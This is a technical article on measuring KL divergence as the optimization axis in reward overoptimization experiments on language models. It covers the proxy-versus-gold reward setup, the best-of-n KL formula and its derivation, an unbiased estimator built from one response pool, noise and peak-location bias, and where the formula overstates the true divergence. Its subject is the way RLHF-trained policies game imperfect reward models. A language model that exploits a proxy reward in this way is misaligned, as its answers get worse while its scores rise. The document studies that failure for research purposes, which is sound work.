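# Measuring KL divergence as the optimization axis in reward overoptimization experiments

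## What the KL axis measures

Reward overoptimization happens when training a language model to score higher on an imperfect measure of quality starts to make its answers worse. It is a risk in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of fitting chat models to human preferences. Because people cannot rate every answer, developers collect a limited number of human comparisons between pairs of answers, fit a second model (the reward model) to predict which answer people prefer, and train the language model to raise its reward model score. This makes the process subject to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. To find how much optimization is possible before quality falls, researchers plot quality against the amount of optimization, which they usually measure as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimized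 model and the model it started from.

### The experiment

Having people rate responses at every stage of optimization would be too expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its score, the gold reward, as the truth. They sampled pairs of responses to the same prompt from a language model and labelled the one with the higher gold reward as preferred. This gave them 100,000 comparisons, of which they held out 10% for testing. On the rest they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, whose score is the proxy reward. They then optimized a language model against the proxy reward alone, starting from a GPT-3 model fine-tuned on human demonstrations. This starting model is the reference policy π₀, where "policy" means a language model viewed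 as a rule for choosing outputs. At each stage they scored the responses with both reward models and plotted both scores against the distance from π₀. The proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose to a peak and then fell.

One example prompt is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among ten responses, the one with the highest proxy reward was "A sponge", with a gold reward of 0.48. Among a hundred, it was a sentence about a tornado, with a much higher proxy reward (0.90) but a gold reward of −0.34. Among 30,000, the answer was a pothole, and the gold reward rose to 0.55. The gold reward rises and then falls cleanly only when averaged over many prompts.

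*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) justifies substituting a gold model for people on the grounds that a small model imitating a strong gold model resembles a large reward model imitating the still more complicated judgment of people. The substitution leaves out any gap between the labels people give and what they actually want, which Gao and colleagues name as their main limitation. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) still uses this design, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion and up to 300,000 comparisons, and treats KL divergence as the budget.

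Gao and colleagues used two optimizers, best-of-n and reinforcement learning (RL). Best-of-n draws n responses from π₀ and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. It changes no weights, and a larger n means more optimization. RL changes the weights in many small steps, each of which makes responses with high proxy reward more likely. There is no direct way to compare n = 64 with 2,000 training steps, but distance from π₀ can be measured for both optimizers.

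### The definition

Write π for the optimized policy. The KL divergence on the axis is

K = average over prompts x, and over responses y drawn from π, of [ log π(y|x) − log π₀(y|x) ].

The bracketed term is the log-ratio of one response, the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under π to its probability under π₀. With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats, each about 1.44 bits. K is never negative, though a single log-ratio can be, and K is zero only when the two policies assign the same probabilities.

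Suppose a prompt has just three possible responses, and optimization has moved most of the probability onto the long one.

| Response | π₀ | π | Log-ratio | π × log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 0.6 | 0.1 | −1.79 | −0.18 |
| Hedged answer | 0.3 | 0.1 | −1.10 | −0.11 |
| Long answer | 0.1 | 0.8 | 2.08 | 1.66 |

The last column adds up to K = 1.37 nats.

The weights in that sum come from π. Averaging the same three log-ratios with the weights of π₀ gives −1.20, and reversing the sign gives a different quantity, KL(π₀‖π), which happens to be close to K in this example. The gap between them grows as optimization continues. If π gives the long answer 98% of the time and each of the others 1%, K is 2.16 nats and KL(π₀‖π) is 3.25. If π gives the long answer every time, K reaches only log 10 = 2.30 nats, while KL(π₀‖π) is infinite, because π never produces responses that π₀ still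 gives. For best-of-n, *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) derives bounds that come to 3.6 nats for K and 94 nats for KL(π₀‖π) at n = 100.

Checking which policy the samples came from is a safer way to tell which KL divergence a plot shows than relying on the words "forward" and "reverse". Mroueh calls KL(π₀‖π) the forward divergence, while *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) seems to use "forward" for KL(π‖π₀).

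Because K is an average over prompts, it doesn't show how the divergence is distributed across them. A K of 5 nats may mean 5 nats on every prompt, or 10 on half of them and none on the rest. The choice of prompts also differs between experiments. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) computes the divergence on samples that the policy produced during training. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) takes prompts from the evaluation set and samples one response to each from the trained policy.

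Real responses are long, and nobody can list them all as in the table. But a language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and the probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it. The logarithm turns this product into a sum:

log π(y|x) − log π₀(y|x) = Σₜ [ log π(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) − log π₀(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) ].

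By the chain rule for KL divergence, K can be computed token by token. At each position in a response sampled from π, take the KL divergence between the two next-token distributions given the preceding tokens. K is the sum of these divergences over the response, averaged over responses from π.

K is a total per response, so it depends on response length. A policy that differs from π₀ by 0.02 nats per token has K = 6 nats if its responses are 300 tokens long and K = 2 nats if they are 100. A training log that reports the mean per token would show 0.02 for both. Anyone plotting a KL value from a log needs to know whether it is a total or a per-token mean, since confusing them changes the value by a factor of the response length.

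### Why nats count as optimization

K measures how much a policy differs from π₀. In a 2022 OpenAI post on best-of-n sampling, Jacob Hilton and Leo Gao argue that it can also be read as an amount of optimization. Suppose a response from π₀ falls into some subset of the possible responses with probability p. Sampling repeatedly from π₀ and keeping the first response that lands in the subset gives a policy that is π₀ restricted to the subset and scaled up by 1/p. Every response this policy can give has the same log-ratio, −log p, so K, the average log-ratio, is exactly −log p.

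Keeping one response in 100 therefore gives a KL divergence of log 100, or about 4.6 nats. Keeping one in 200 gives about 5.3 nats, because each halving of the subset adds log 2, or about 0.69 nats. K measures how selective the optimizer has been, on a logarithmic scale. Bai and colleagues point to an earlier analysis of rejection sampling for summarization that used the same rule, plotting the mean reward of the top k of N samples against log(N/k).

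Best-of-n is nearly the same, since it keeps roughly the top 1/n of the distribution. Under conditions covered in the next section, its exact KL divergence is log n − (n−1)/n, a little less than one nat below log n.

Hilton and Gao report that in settings such as summarization they could typically reach about 10 nats with RL before the true objective started to fall. Under the selection reading, 10 nats corresponds to keeping one response in 22,000, and best-of-n would need n near 60,000 to reach it. Bai and colleagues mention that K was typically below 100 in their RL runs, and best-of-n could not reach values near 100 in practice.

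But this argument applies to any subset of responses. Keeping only responses that begin with a rare letter produces the same KL as keeping an equally probable set of the best ones, but doesn't improve quality. Gao and colleagues make the same point about trained policies: some changes to a policy raise K without raising either reward, and some very small, targeted changes alter behaviour a great deal. K measures how far the policy has moved, and it measures optimization only to the extent that the optimizer moves the policy in useful directions. This is a reason to trust the axis more within one method than between two.

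What K does supply, whatever the method, is a ceiling. Aouad and colleagues prove it in a few lines for rewards that follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ under the reference policy. For any positive number t, the gain in average reward over π₀ is at most K/t + tσ²/2. The choice t = √(2K)/σ makes that expression smallest, and what remains is

gain ≤ σ√(2K).

A policy 2 nats from π₀ can gain at most two standard deviations of reward, and a policy 8 nats away can gain at most four. Mroueh proves the same bound for any reward with sub-Gaussian tails, meaning that extreme scores under π₀ are no more common than in a normal distribution. The bound can fail if the tails are fatter.

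### Why the plots use the square root

The ceiling already contains a square root, and most published curves use d = √K on the horizontal axis. Bai and colleagues arrive at the same square root in a different way, by considering only small changes to the policy.

Suppose the optimized policy differs from π₀ by a small step of size ε, so that π(y|x) = π₀(y|x)·(1 + ε·h(y)), where h is positive for responses that gain probability and negative for those that lose it. The average reward of π is a sum of probabilities times rewards, so it changes in proportion to ε. K is zero at ε = 0 and can never be negative, so it has a minimum there and its linear term vanishes. The leading term is quadratic, K ≈ ε²·Var(h)/2, so for small steps the change in average reward is approximately proportional to √K.

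In the three-response example, moving two percentage points of probability from the short answer to the long one gives a KL divergence of 0.0022 nats. Moving four points gives 0.0085 nats, nearly four times as much, and exactly doubles the reward gain.

Working the constants through gives

gain ≈ ρ·σ·√(2K),

where ρ is the correlation, across responses from π₀, between h and the reward. This is the ceiling multiplied by ρ. A step that raises the probability of each response exactly in line with its reward has ρ = 1 and touches the ceiling; a step unrelated to reward has ρ = 0 and spends its nats on nothing. The slope of a curve near the origin, on a plot against d, is then a measure of how well the optimizer is aiming.

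Bai and colleagues add that the starting policy must not already be optimized for the reward, because the reward's linear term would also vanish at a maximum. This assumption is usually safe for a model fresh from supervised training, but less so when the reference policy came from an earlier round of RL.

They offered the argument to explain what they had already seen in their own runs, with policies of seven sizes from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Reward-model score was roughly linear in √K for much of training, and when all the policies were trained against the same reward model, their curves were roughly parallel. They cut short some runs of the smaller models, which were unstable. They inferred from the roughly linear relationship that the policy changes only a little during most of RLHF.

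A straight line in a plot of reward against √K does not seem to be enough to show that the step was small. If rewards under π₀ are normally distributed, the policy with the highest reward at a given K gains σ√(2K) at every K, so the line would be straight even for a large step. A K of 10 nats is also not small for a whole response, because it means that a typical response from π is about 22,000 times likelier under π than under π₀. The change may still be small per token (10 nats over 200 tokens is 0.05 nats each), which is perhaps the better way to understand the claim that the step was small.

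Bai and colleagues also guessed that the line might be an upper bound on reward as a function of K, and the proofs by Mroueh and by Aouad and colleagues bear them out, given the condition on the tails. A bound is not a prediction, though. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* gives an exact result for the policy that best trades reward against a KL penalty of strength λ. That policy's log-ratio is the reward divided by λ, minus a constant for each prompt. Averaging this over π gives K, averaging it over π₀ gives −KL(π₀‖π), and subtracting the second from the first removes the constant:

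gain = λ·[ KL(π‖π₀) + KL(π₀‖π) ].

The gain depends on the KL divergence in both directions, but the axis measures only one. The best policies for two reward models with the same σ can reach the same K and yield different gains, because their KL divergences in the other direction differ.

All of this applies to the reward being optimized, which in these experiments is the proxy, and even there the linear relationship with d is approximate. Gao and colleagues saw an early bend in the proxy curves, and a linear fit in d predicted them poorly at larger distances. For the gold reward, they kept d as the variable and fitted curves with an extra term that lowers the reward as d grows. Their plots label the horizontal axis with K in nats but space it on a square-root scale, so equal steps along the axis are equal steps in d, and a peak twice as far from the origin as another is at four times the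 KL divergence.

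## The best-of-n formula and how to use it

The horizontal position of a point on a best-of-n curve is its KL divergence, which depends only on n and needs no measurement if the n draws never repeat a response and no two responses tie on proxy reward. One batch of responses per prompt also gives the vertical position for every n, so the whole curve needs no more responses than its rightmost point.

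### Deriving the formula

For a given prompt, we can represent each response by its quantile u, the probability that a fresh draw from π₀ gets an equal or lower proxy reward. When the response is itself drawn from π₀, u is uniform on [0, 1].

Best-of-n draws n of these numbers and keeps the largest. The largest falls below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ. Differentiating gives the density of the winner, n·u^(n−1). Under π₀ the density is 1 everywhere, so the log-ratio of a response at quantile u is

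log n + (n−1)·log u.

The log-ratio is largest at u = 1, where it equals log n, so best-of-n makes the best responses n times as likely and increases no response's probability by a larger factor. At lower u the log-ratio becomes negative. With n = 4, every response below u = 0.63 becomes less likely.

K is the average of this log-ratio over the responses that best-of-n returns. The only unknown part is the average of log u, which integration by parts settles:

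∫₀¹ n·u^(n−1)·log u du = [uⁿ·log u]₀¹ − ∫₀¹ u^(n−1) du = −1/n.

Multiplying by (n−1) and adding log n gives

K = log n − (n−1)/n.

The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling is less than log n, which is the KL divergence of keeping exactly the top 1/n of the distribution. It is lower because all n draws miss the top 1/n with probability (1−1/n)ⁿ, about 37% for large n, and the best sample then comes from further down.

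The formula is the same for every prompt and reward model because best-of-n uses only the order of the scores. Stretching or squashing the reward scale therefore has no effect, and two proxy reward models compared at the same n also have the same K.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal et al., 2025) derives the best-of-n distribution from the same uniform quantiles and states when the formula is accurate. Rewards must be unique, and the n draws must rarely contain repeated responses. The second condition is written as n²δ ≪ 1, where δ is the probability of the most likely response. The n is squared because n draws contain about n²/2 pairs, any of which could be the same response twice. At n = 1,000, δ must be far below one in a million. Where these conditions fail, the formula is only an upper bound on K, and the next section covers the size of the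 gap.

| n | log n | K (nats) | d = √K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 1.39 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 16 | 2.77 | 1.84 | 1.35 |
| 64 | 4.16 | 3.17 | 1.78 |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 5.91 | 2.43 |
| 60,000 | 11.00 | 10.0 | 3.16 |

When n is large, each additional nat requires about e (2.7) times as many samples. The factor is larger when n is small. Adding one nat at n = 2 requires increasing n to about 8, or about four times as many samples. The last two rows of the table are 4 nats apart and differ by a factor of 60 in samples. Reaching 20 nats would take about 1.3 billion responses to every prompt.

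### From a footnote to a convention

The formula entered the literature on language models in an appendix footnote to *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020), which gives it without a derivation. Stiennon and colleagues ran best-of-n with n up to 2,048 against three reward models and against ROUGE, a word-overlap metric for summaries. They used the formula to measure how far the resulting policies were from the supervised model that supplied the samples. At n = 2,048, it gives a KL divergence of 6.6 nats.

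The 2022 OpenAI post by Hilton and Gao brought the best-of-n formula to a wider audience, with the condition that the distribution has "no point masses", meaning that no single response has nonzero probability. Gao and colleagues then used the formula to compute the horizontal axis of their best-of-n plots. They chose a functional form for the gold-reward curve using data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and only afterwards ran n = 60,000 to test whether the form still fit out to 10 nats, again relying on the formula for the KL values.

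Beirami and colleagues count six works from 2020 to 2024 that state the formula as an equality. More recent papers describe the formula differently but still use it. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) write that the divergence is "at most" log n − (n−1)/n, which is about 4.5 nats at their largest n, 256. Aouad and colleagues call the same expression the conventional coordinate for optimization pressure.

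### A whole curve from one pool

Estimating the gold reward of best-of-n by running it many times and averaging the winners' gold rewards is very wasteful. Each run uses n responses to produce one gold reward, and the responses drawn for n = 64 are not reused for n = 16.

Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) describe a better way in an appendix to *WebGPT*. They needed to predict how people would rate best-of-n answers from WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that browses the web to answer questions. They draw one pool of N responses to a question and consider every possible subset of n responses. The estimate is the average gold reward of the responses with the highest proxy reward in each subset. Each subset is a valid best-of-n sample, so the estimate is unbiased for any n up to N.

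Nobody has to enumerate the subsets. Sort the pool by proxy reward from worst (rank 1) to best (rank N). The response at rank i wins a subset exactly when the other n−1 members all come from the i−1 responses below it. Writing C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a, its share of the wins is

wᵢ = C(i−1, n−1) / C(N, n),

and the estimate is the sum of wᵢ times the gold reward at rank i.

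For example, suppose a pool of N = 4 answers has gold rewards of 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.3, ordered from lowest to highest proxy score, so the answer with the highest proxy score is a poor one. For n = 2 there are six pairs. The rank 4 answer has the higher proxy score in three of them, rank 3 in two, rank 2 in one, and rank 1 in none.

| Proxy rank | Gold reward | Weight, n = 1 | Weight, n = 2 | Weight, n = 3 | Weight, n = 4 |
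|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (worst) | 0.1 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1/4 | 2/6 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 4 (best) | 0.3 | 1/4 | 3/6 | 3/4 | 1 |
| Estimated gold reward | | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.30 |

Four responses are enough to produce a rise, a peak at n = 2 and a fall. This pattern means nothing on one prompt, but averaging many such rows over prompts gives the overoptimization curve.

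The full procedure is short:

1. Draw N responses from π₀ to each prompt, with the sampling settings that define π₀. A pool drawn at a lower temperature measures distance from the lower-temperature policy.
2. Score every response once with the proxy reward model and once with the gold one.
3. Sort each pool by proxy reward.
4. For each n on the grid, compute the weights and the weighted sum of gold rewards, and the same sum of proxy rewards if the plot is to show both.
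5. Average over prompts and plot the result at K = log n − (n−1)/n, or at its square root.

Testing another proxy reward model requires repeating only the proxy scoring, since the responses and their gold rewards stay the same. Nakano and colleagues used a second reward model, trained on a separate split of the data, as the gold model. Its estimates matched human preference well up to n = 64, or 3.2 nats. They expected it to overestimate human preference at large enough n, because the second model would become overoptimized too.

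Large binomial coefficients overflow in code. For example, C(8,192, 4,096) has more than 2,400 digits. It is simpler to start at the top rank, where the weight is n/N, and multiply by (i−n)/(i−1) to get the weight at rank i−1 from the weight at rank i. A quick check is that the weights must sum to one.

A subtler mistake is to sort the pool by gold reward instead of proxy reward. Code benchmarks use the same weights to estimate the chance that at least one of k attempts passes, and *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses them for the expected reward of the best of k attempts. Both methods rank responses by the same reward they report, so their estimates can never fall as k increases. Sorting by gold reward would likewise produce a curve without a peak, whatever the proxy is like.

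When two responses have the same proxy reward, a sorting routine ranks one above the other by an arbitrary rule, often the order in which the model generated them, and the higher one gets more weight. *Holdout Best-of-N* (Shah and Li, 2026) averages the weights within each group of tied responses, which amounts to breaking ties at random.

Shah and Li mainly address a bias in the proxy curve that arises when the proxy is a language model whose ratings of the same response vary from one call to the next. The winner is then chosen partly for a lucky rating, so averaging the same ratings used to choose it makes the proxy curve rise with n even when all the responses are equally good. A reward model that always gives the same response the same score does not have this problem. To remove the bias, Shah and Li collect several ratings per response, choose the winner using all but one, and evaluate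 it with the one they held back, rotating through the ratings. They prove that this estimate is unbiased when the ratings are independent, though for a selector that uses one fewer rating. The gold curve is unaffected as long as the noise in the gold scores is unrelated to the noise in the proxy.

Another shortcut is to sample from the pool with replacement. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (2020) analyses this for hyperparameter searches, where the quantity of interest is the expected best result of n trials, and shows that the with-replacement estimate is too low on average. In an overoptimization plot, the shortcut distorts the horizontal axis. Drawing N times with replacement from N responses finds only about 63% of them, so the point plotted at n = N really shows best-of-0.63N and belongs almost half a nat further left. A peak near the end of the pool will therefore appear at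 too large a K. Estimators can also be judged on variance and mean squared error, and *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (2021) compares estimators of this kind on both. But when the result is the position of a peak, a systematic shift along the axis seems worse than some extra noise.

### Why the right-hand end is unreliable

The subset average is unbiased for every n up to N, but its noise varies with n. At n = N there is only one subset, so each prompt contributes a single response. At smaller n the average spreads its weight over more of the pool.

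The effective sample size, one over the sum of the squared weights, is the number of equally weighted responses that would give about as noisy an estimate. It is close to 2N/n − 1 once n exceeds about ten.

| n | Distance from the right-hand end (nats) | Effective responses per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| N | 0 | 1 |
| N/2 | 0.7 | 3 |
| N/4 | 1.4 | 7 |
| N/10 | 2.3 | 19 |

The last 1.4 nats of any best-of-n curve therefore come from seven or fewer responses per prompt. A larger pool of responses moves this stretch to higher KL but doesn't shorten it.

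Suppose gold reward has a standard deviation of 1 among the responses that compete for the top rank. With 1,000 prompts, the choice of responses alone adds a standard error of about 0.03 at n = N and 0.01 at n = N/4. With 128 prompts, it adds 0.09 at n = N. This error can be as large as the effects under study. In Wang and colleagues' RL runs, gold reward fell by between 0.00 and 0.10 standard deviations from its peak to the end of training.

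The noise is also hard to see because neighbouring points on the curve move together. Each prompt's top-ranked response already has half the weight at n = N/2, and it has all of it at n = N. If a few of these responses happen to be bad, the end of the curve bends smoothly downwards, which looks just like overoptimization. Unusually good ones can also hide a real decline.

Taking the highest point of such a curve as the peak tends to overestimate the peak's height, even though every point is unbiased. This is because the highest point is selected partly for its noise. The noise is greatest on the right, so on a plateau the apparent peak tends to shift towards the end of the pool. Wang and colleagues smooth their RL curves before locating a peak, to keep noise from inflating it. Smoothing helps much less at the end of a best-of-n curve, because the points being averaged share most of their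 responses. If the highest point is at n = N, the experiment has not found a peak, and the true peak may well lie at a larger K.

Shah and Li compute error bars by making one estimate per prompt and taking the standard error across prompts, which includes the noise from drawing the pool. They warn against treating the responses within one pool as independent replicates. If several pools share a prompt, they average their estimates first. To estimate the uncertainty in a peak's location, it is better to resample whole prompts with replacement a few hundred times, recomputing the entire curve and recording where its maximum falls each time. If the maxima scatter across 3 nats, the peak's location is uncertain by about that much, even if the original curve looked smooth.

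### Choosing the pool and the grid

The largest K on the plot sets the minimum pool size N. Since K is close to log n − 1, the n required is about e^(K+1), or roughly 400 for 5 nats, 1,100 for 6 and 8,100 for 8. Nakano and colleagues require only that N be at least as large as the largest n. That keeps the estimate unbiased, but if N equals the largest n, the estimate at the end of the curve uses only one response per prompt.

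Whether to enlarge the pool or add prompts depends on which is scarce. Suppose we can generate a million responses and the largest n is 1,000. With 1,000 prompts and pools of 1,000, the last point on the curve is based on 1,000 independent responses. With 500 prompts and pools of 2,000, it is based on about 1,500. That is somewhat better, but it uses half as many prompts, and prompts differ in how much they gain from selection. Adding prompts is the better choice unless the variation within prompts is much larger than the variation between them. Once suitable prompts run out, only the pool can be enlarged, and four times the largest n is a reasonable target. For a curve to 5 nats on 1,000 prompts, this comes to about 1.6 million responses.

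The same rule applies when the pool already exists. Wang and colleagues drew 256 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which reaches 4.5 nats, so the part of such a curve beyond n = 64 (3.2 nats) deserves more caution than the rest. An experimenter who does not know where the peak will be can first run a small pool on a few hundred prompts, then size the full pool so that the suspected peak lies below N/4.

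Adding a value of n takes almost no compute, since it only requires new weights on existing scores. Equal steps in n would crowd nearly all the points into the right-hand end of the axis, so n should grow by a constant factor. At large n, doubling gives steps of about 0.7 nats, and a factor of 1.4 gives steps of about 0.35. If the axis is d, the square root of the KL divergence, the points are sparse at the left end instead. For example, n = 1 and n = 2 are 0.44 apart in d, while n = 512 and n = 1,024 are only 0.15 apart. Using every whole number from 1 to 8, followed by steps of a constant factor, covers both ends. This still leaves a gap between n = 1 and n = 2, where the slope near the origin would show most clearly. Beirami and colleagues extend the best-of-n distribution to fractional n mathematically, but say it is not obvious how to sample from it.

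## How far the best-of-n formula overstates the true divergence

The derivation of log n − (n−1)/n treats every quantile between 0 and 1 as a separate response. A language model with a finite vocabulary and a length limit can produce only finitely many responses, and each one covers a range of quantiles as wide as its probability. Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula is therefore an upper bound on the KL divergence of best-of-n. The error is negligible for a request to write an essay, but the formula can be several nats too high for a question with one likely answer.

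### The exact probabilities

Rank the possible responses to a prompt by proxy reward, and suppose for now that no two of them tie. Write F(y) for the probability that a draw from π₀ scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) for the probability that it scores strictly lower, so that F(y) − F⁻(y) = π₀(y). By the same reasoning as for quantiles, the best of n draws scores no higher than y with probability F(y)ⁿ and strictly lower with probability F⁻(y)ⁿ. Best-of-n therefore returns y with probability

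π⁽ⁿ⁾(y) = F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ.

Take the three responses from the first section, and suppose the proxy reward ranks the short answer lowest and the long answer highest. With n = 4:

| Response | π₀ | F | Best-of-4 | Log-ratio | Best-of-4 × log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.130 | −1.53 | −0.20 |
| Hedged answer | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.527 | 0.56 | 0.30 |
| Long answer | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.344 | 1.24 | 0.42 |

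The last column adds up to K = 0.52 nats, while the formula gives 0.64 for n = 4 on every prompt.

### Why the error always goes one way

The KL divergence between the largest of n uniformly drawn quantiles and a single uniform draw is exactly log n − (n−1)/n. Best-of-n on a real model then maps the largest quantile to the response that covers it. In the example, every quantile between 0.6 and 0.9 becomes the hedged answer, so the quantile's position within that range is lost. Sampling from π₀ applies the same mapping to a single uniform draw. Applying the same mapping to two distributions can never increase the KL divergence between them (the data-processing inequality), so K for the responses is at most log n − (n−1)/n.

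The chain rule also shows that the formula exceeds K by exactly the KL divergence between the distribution of the winner's position within its stretch and the uniform distribution, averaged over the responses that best-of-n returns. Winners are not uniform within a stretch, because a quantile near the top beats more rivals than one near the bottom. In the example the gap is 0.11 nats, of which the short answer contributes 0.08, the hedged answer 0.03 and the long answer 0.001. The short answer wins only 13% of the time, but its stretch is the widest.

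Mroueh reached the same bound without assuming a finite list of responses. Applying a suitable non-decreasing function to an exponentially distributed random number can produce any distribution of rewards. The best of n rewards is then the same function applied to the largest of n such numbers. The KL divergence between the largest and a single one is log n − (n−1)/n, and applying the function cannot raise it. This extends the bound to continuous outputs, such as the images that diffusion models generate. Mroueh also gives the conditions for equality, which are infinitely many possible outputs, a different reward for each, and a cumulative distribution of rewards that is continuous and strictly increasing. A language model with a length limit cannot meet the first condition exactly because it has finitely many possible outputs.

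Mroueh's version also allows different responses to share a reward. If best-of-n breaks ties at random, it chooses among tied responses in proportion to their probabilities under π₀, so they all have the same log-ratio and count as one response with their combined probability. If a proxy gives whole-number scores from 1 to 10, K therefore depends on at most ten outcomes per prompt, however varied the responses are.

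Beirami and colleagues also extend the bound to methods that select during generation. These methods draw n continuations of a fixed number of tokens, keep the best one, and repeat until the response ends. K is then at most the formula's value times the average number of blocks. With ten blocks and n = 4, the bound is 6.4 nats. For selection among whole responses, the formula gives the same value when n is about 1,600. Short blocks are more likely to be identical than whole responses are, so the true value may be well below this bound.

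### A prompt with two responses

Beirami and colleagues' simplest example has two equally likely responses, one better than the other. Best-of-n returns the worse one only when all n draws produce it, which has probability 2⁻ⁿ. The exact divergence is

K = log 2 − h(2⁻ⁿ), where h(p) = −p·log p − (1−p)·log(1−p).

| n | Formula (nats) | True K (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
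| 8 | 1.20 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.69 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 0.69 |

The true divergence can never exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, because selection can at most double the probability of the better response, from 50% to 100%. By n = 8, best-of-n returns that response 99.6% of the time, and the policy has almost stopped changing. The formula's value keeps growing with log n, so a plot that uses it would show gold reward holding steady beyond about 1 nat. Readers could take that plateau as evidence that the proxy tolerates a lot of optimization, when almost no further optimization took place.

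This case can arise in practice. If the proxy is whether a program passes a set of software tests, and half the model's programs pass, then the two groups of tied programs behave exactly like the two responses. A pass rate of 10% would raise the ceiling on the true divergence to log 10, or 2.3 nats.

For every prompt, K has a ceiling of log(1/ε), where ε is the probability under π₀ of the best response, or the total probability of all responses tied for best. K grows with n and approaches this ceiling because the log-ratio rises with rank and a larger n shifts weight towards higher ranks.

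### Bounds on the gap

The ceiling gives a simple lower bound on the error. Subtracting log(1/ε) from the formula leaves

gap ≥ log(nε) − (n−1)/n,

which is about log(nε) − 1 for large n. Beirami and colleagues derive a sharper bound that is positive for every n above 1 and has the same logarithmic growth. The product nε is the number of times the best response should turn up among the n draws. If it has probability 1% and n is 1,000, it should turn up ten times, and the formula is at least 1.3 nats too high. In the two-response example at n = 64, the simple bound gives 2.48 nats, and the actual gap is also 2.48.

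In the other direction, they prove that

gap ≤ 2n(n−1)·Σ π₀(y)² ≤ 2n(n−1)·δ,

where the sum runs over all responses and δ is the probability of the most likely one. With n = 1,000 and δ = 10⁻⁸, the gap is at most 0.02 nats, too small to see on any plot.

The upper bound can be far larger than the actual gap. If 10,000 responses are equally likely and n is 1,000, the bound is 200 nats, far more than the formula itself, but the gap is about 0.0004. The bound grows with Σ π₀(y)², the chance that two draws coincide, so it counts every coincidence in the pool, while the error comes almost entirely from responses that win. If a model answers 30% of the time with a stock refusal that the proxy ranks last, the pool will contain many identical refusals, but with n = 16 a refusal wins less than once in a hundred million tries. If the proxy ranks the refusal first, the true divergence K can never exceed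 log(1/0.3), or 1.2 nats. The condition n²δ ≪ 1 from the previous section is therefore enough to make the formula accurate, but the formula is also accurate for many prompts that fail it, because the error depends on whether n times the probability of the typical winner is small.

### How the formula performs in tests

Beirami and colleagues first compared the formula with the exact divergence, K, on sets of L equally likely responses, where L was 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000. In each case K levelled off once n was about as large as L. For large L, calculating the gap from the exact probabilities shows that the formula fails abruptly.

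| n / L | Gap between formula and true K (nats) |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0004 |
| 1 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 1.30 |
| 100 | 3.61 |

The formula is still a good approximation at n = L, even though most pools already contain many repeats. At n = 10L it overstates the divergence by more than a nat, and each further factor of ten in n adds about 2.3 nats to the error.

They then chose cases where the best response is rare. In one, there are five possible responses. The best has probability 0.0001, and the other four share the rest equally. At n = 100, best-of-n almost always returns the best of the four common responses, and K is 1.41 nats, while the formula gives 3.62. At n = 1,000, K is 1.82 and the formula gives 5.91. K climbs quickly only around n = 10,000, when the pool usually contains the rare response, and then levels off at log 10,000, or 9.2 nats. In another case, the three best of 200 responses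 have probabilities of 0.00001, 0.001 and 0.1, and K climbs in steps as n becomes large enough for the pool to usually contain each one. The formula rises smoothly in both cases, so its error shrinks and grows again as n increases, and no constant correction can fix the axis.

Their tests on a real model used Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 chat model, sampled at temperature one on four prompts from Alpaca, a public set of instructions. The prompts asked the model to describe the function of a computer motherboard, give three tips for staying healthy, name the capital of France, and turn a sentence about tomorrow's rain into a yes/no question. For two prompts that leave the model little choice, such as the one about France, the formula was already a loose bound near n = 20, where it gives 2.0 nats. For example, if the model gives its most likely answer 90% of the time and the proxy also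 scores that answer highest, K cannot exceed 0.11 nats at any n.

This evidence shows that the problem can arise at small n on ordinary prompts, but it gives little idea of how common it is. Beirami and colleagues describe the four prompts as cherry-picked. The reward was the probability of the response under the reference model, so the best response was also the most likely one, and ε was as large as it could be. A second reward, which was higher for shorter responses, gave similar results, but shorter responses also tend to be probable. A learned reward model that gives higher scores to long, detailed answers would probably produce fewer repeated winners on the same prompts.

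### A better estimate

To replace the formula, Beirami and colleagues start from a case where the probability ε of the best response is known. Its stretch of quantiles runs from 1−ε to 1. They merge that stretch into a single response and leave all the lower quantiles unmerged, as the formula does. With q = (1−ε)ⁿ, the probability that none of the n draws produces the best response, the result is

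d_n(ε) = q·[log n + (n−1)·log(1−ε) − (n−1)/n] + (1−q)·log((1−q)/ε).

This is a proven upper bound on K, because it merges only one response and merging the others could only lower it. But finding ε requires knowing the best possible response, which an experimenter usually doesn't. Their estimator therefore uses the probability under π₀ of whichever response won. It sums the winner's token log-probabilities, converts the total to a probability, evaluates d_n there, and averages over many winners.

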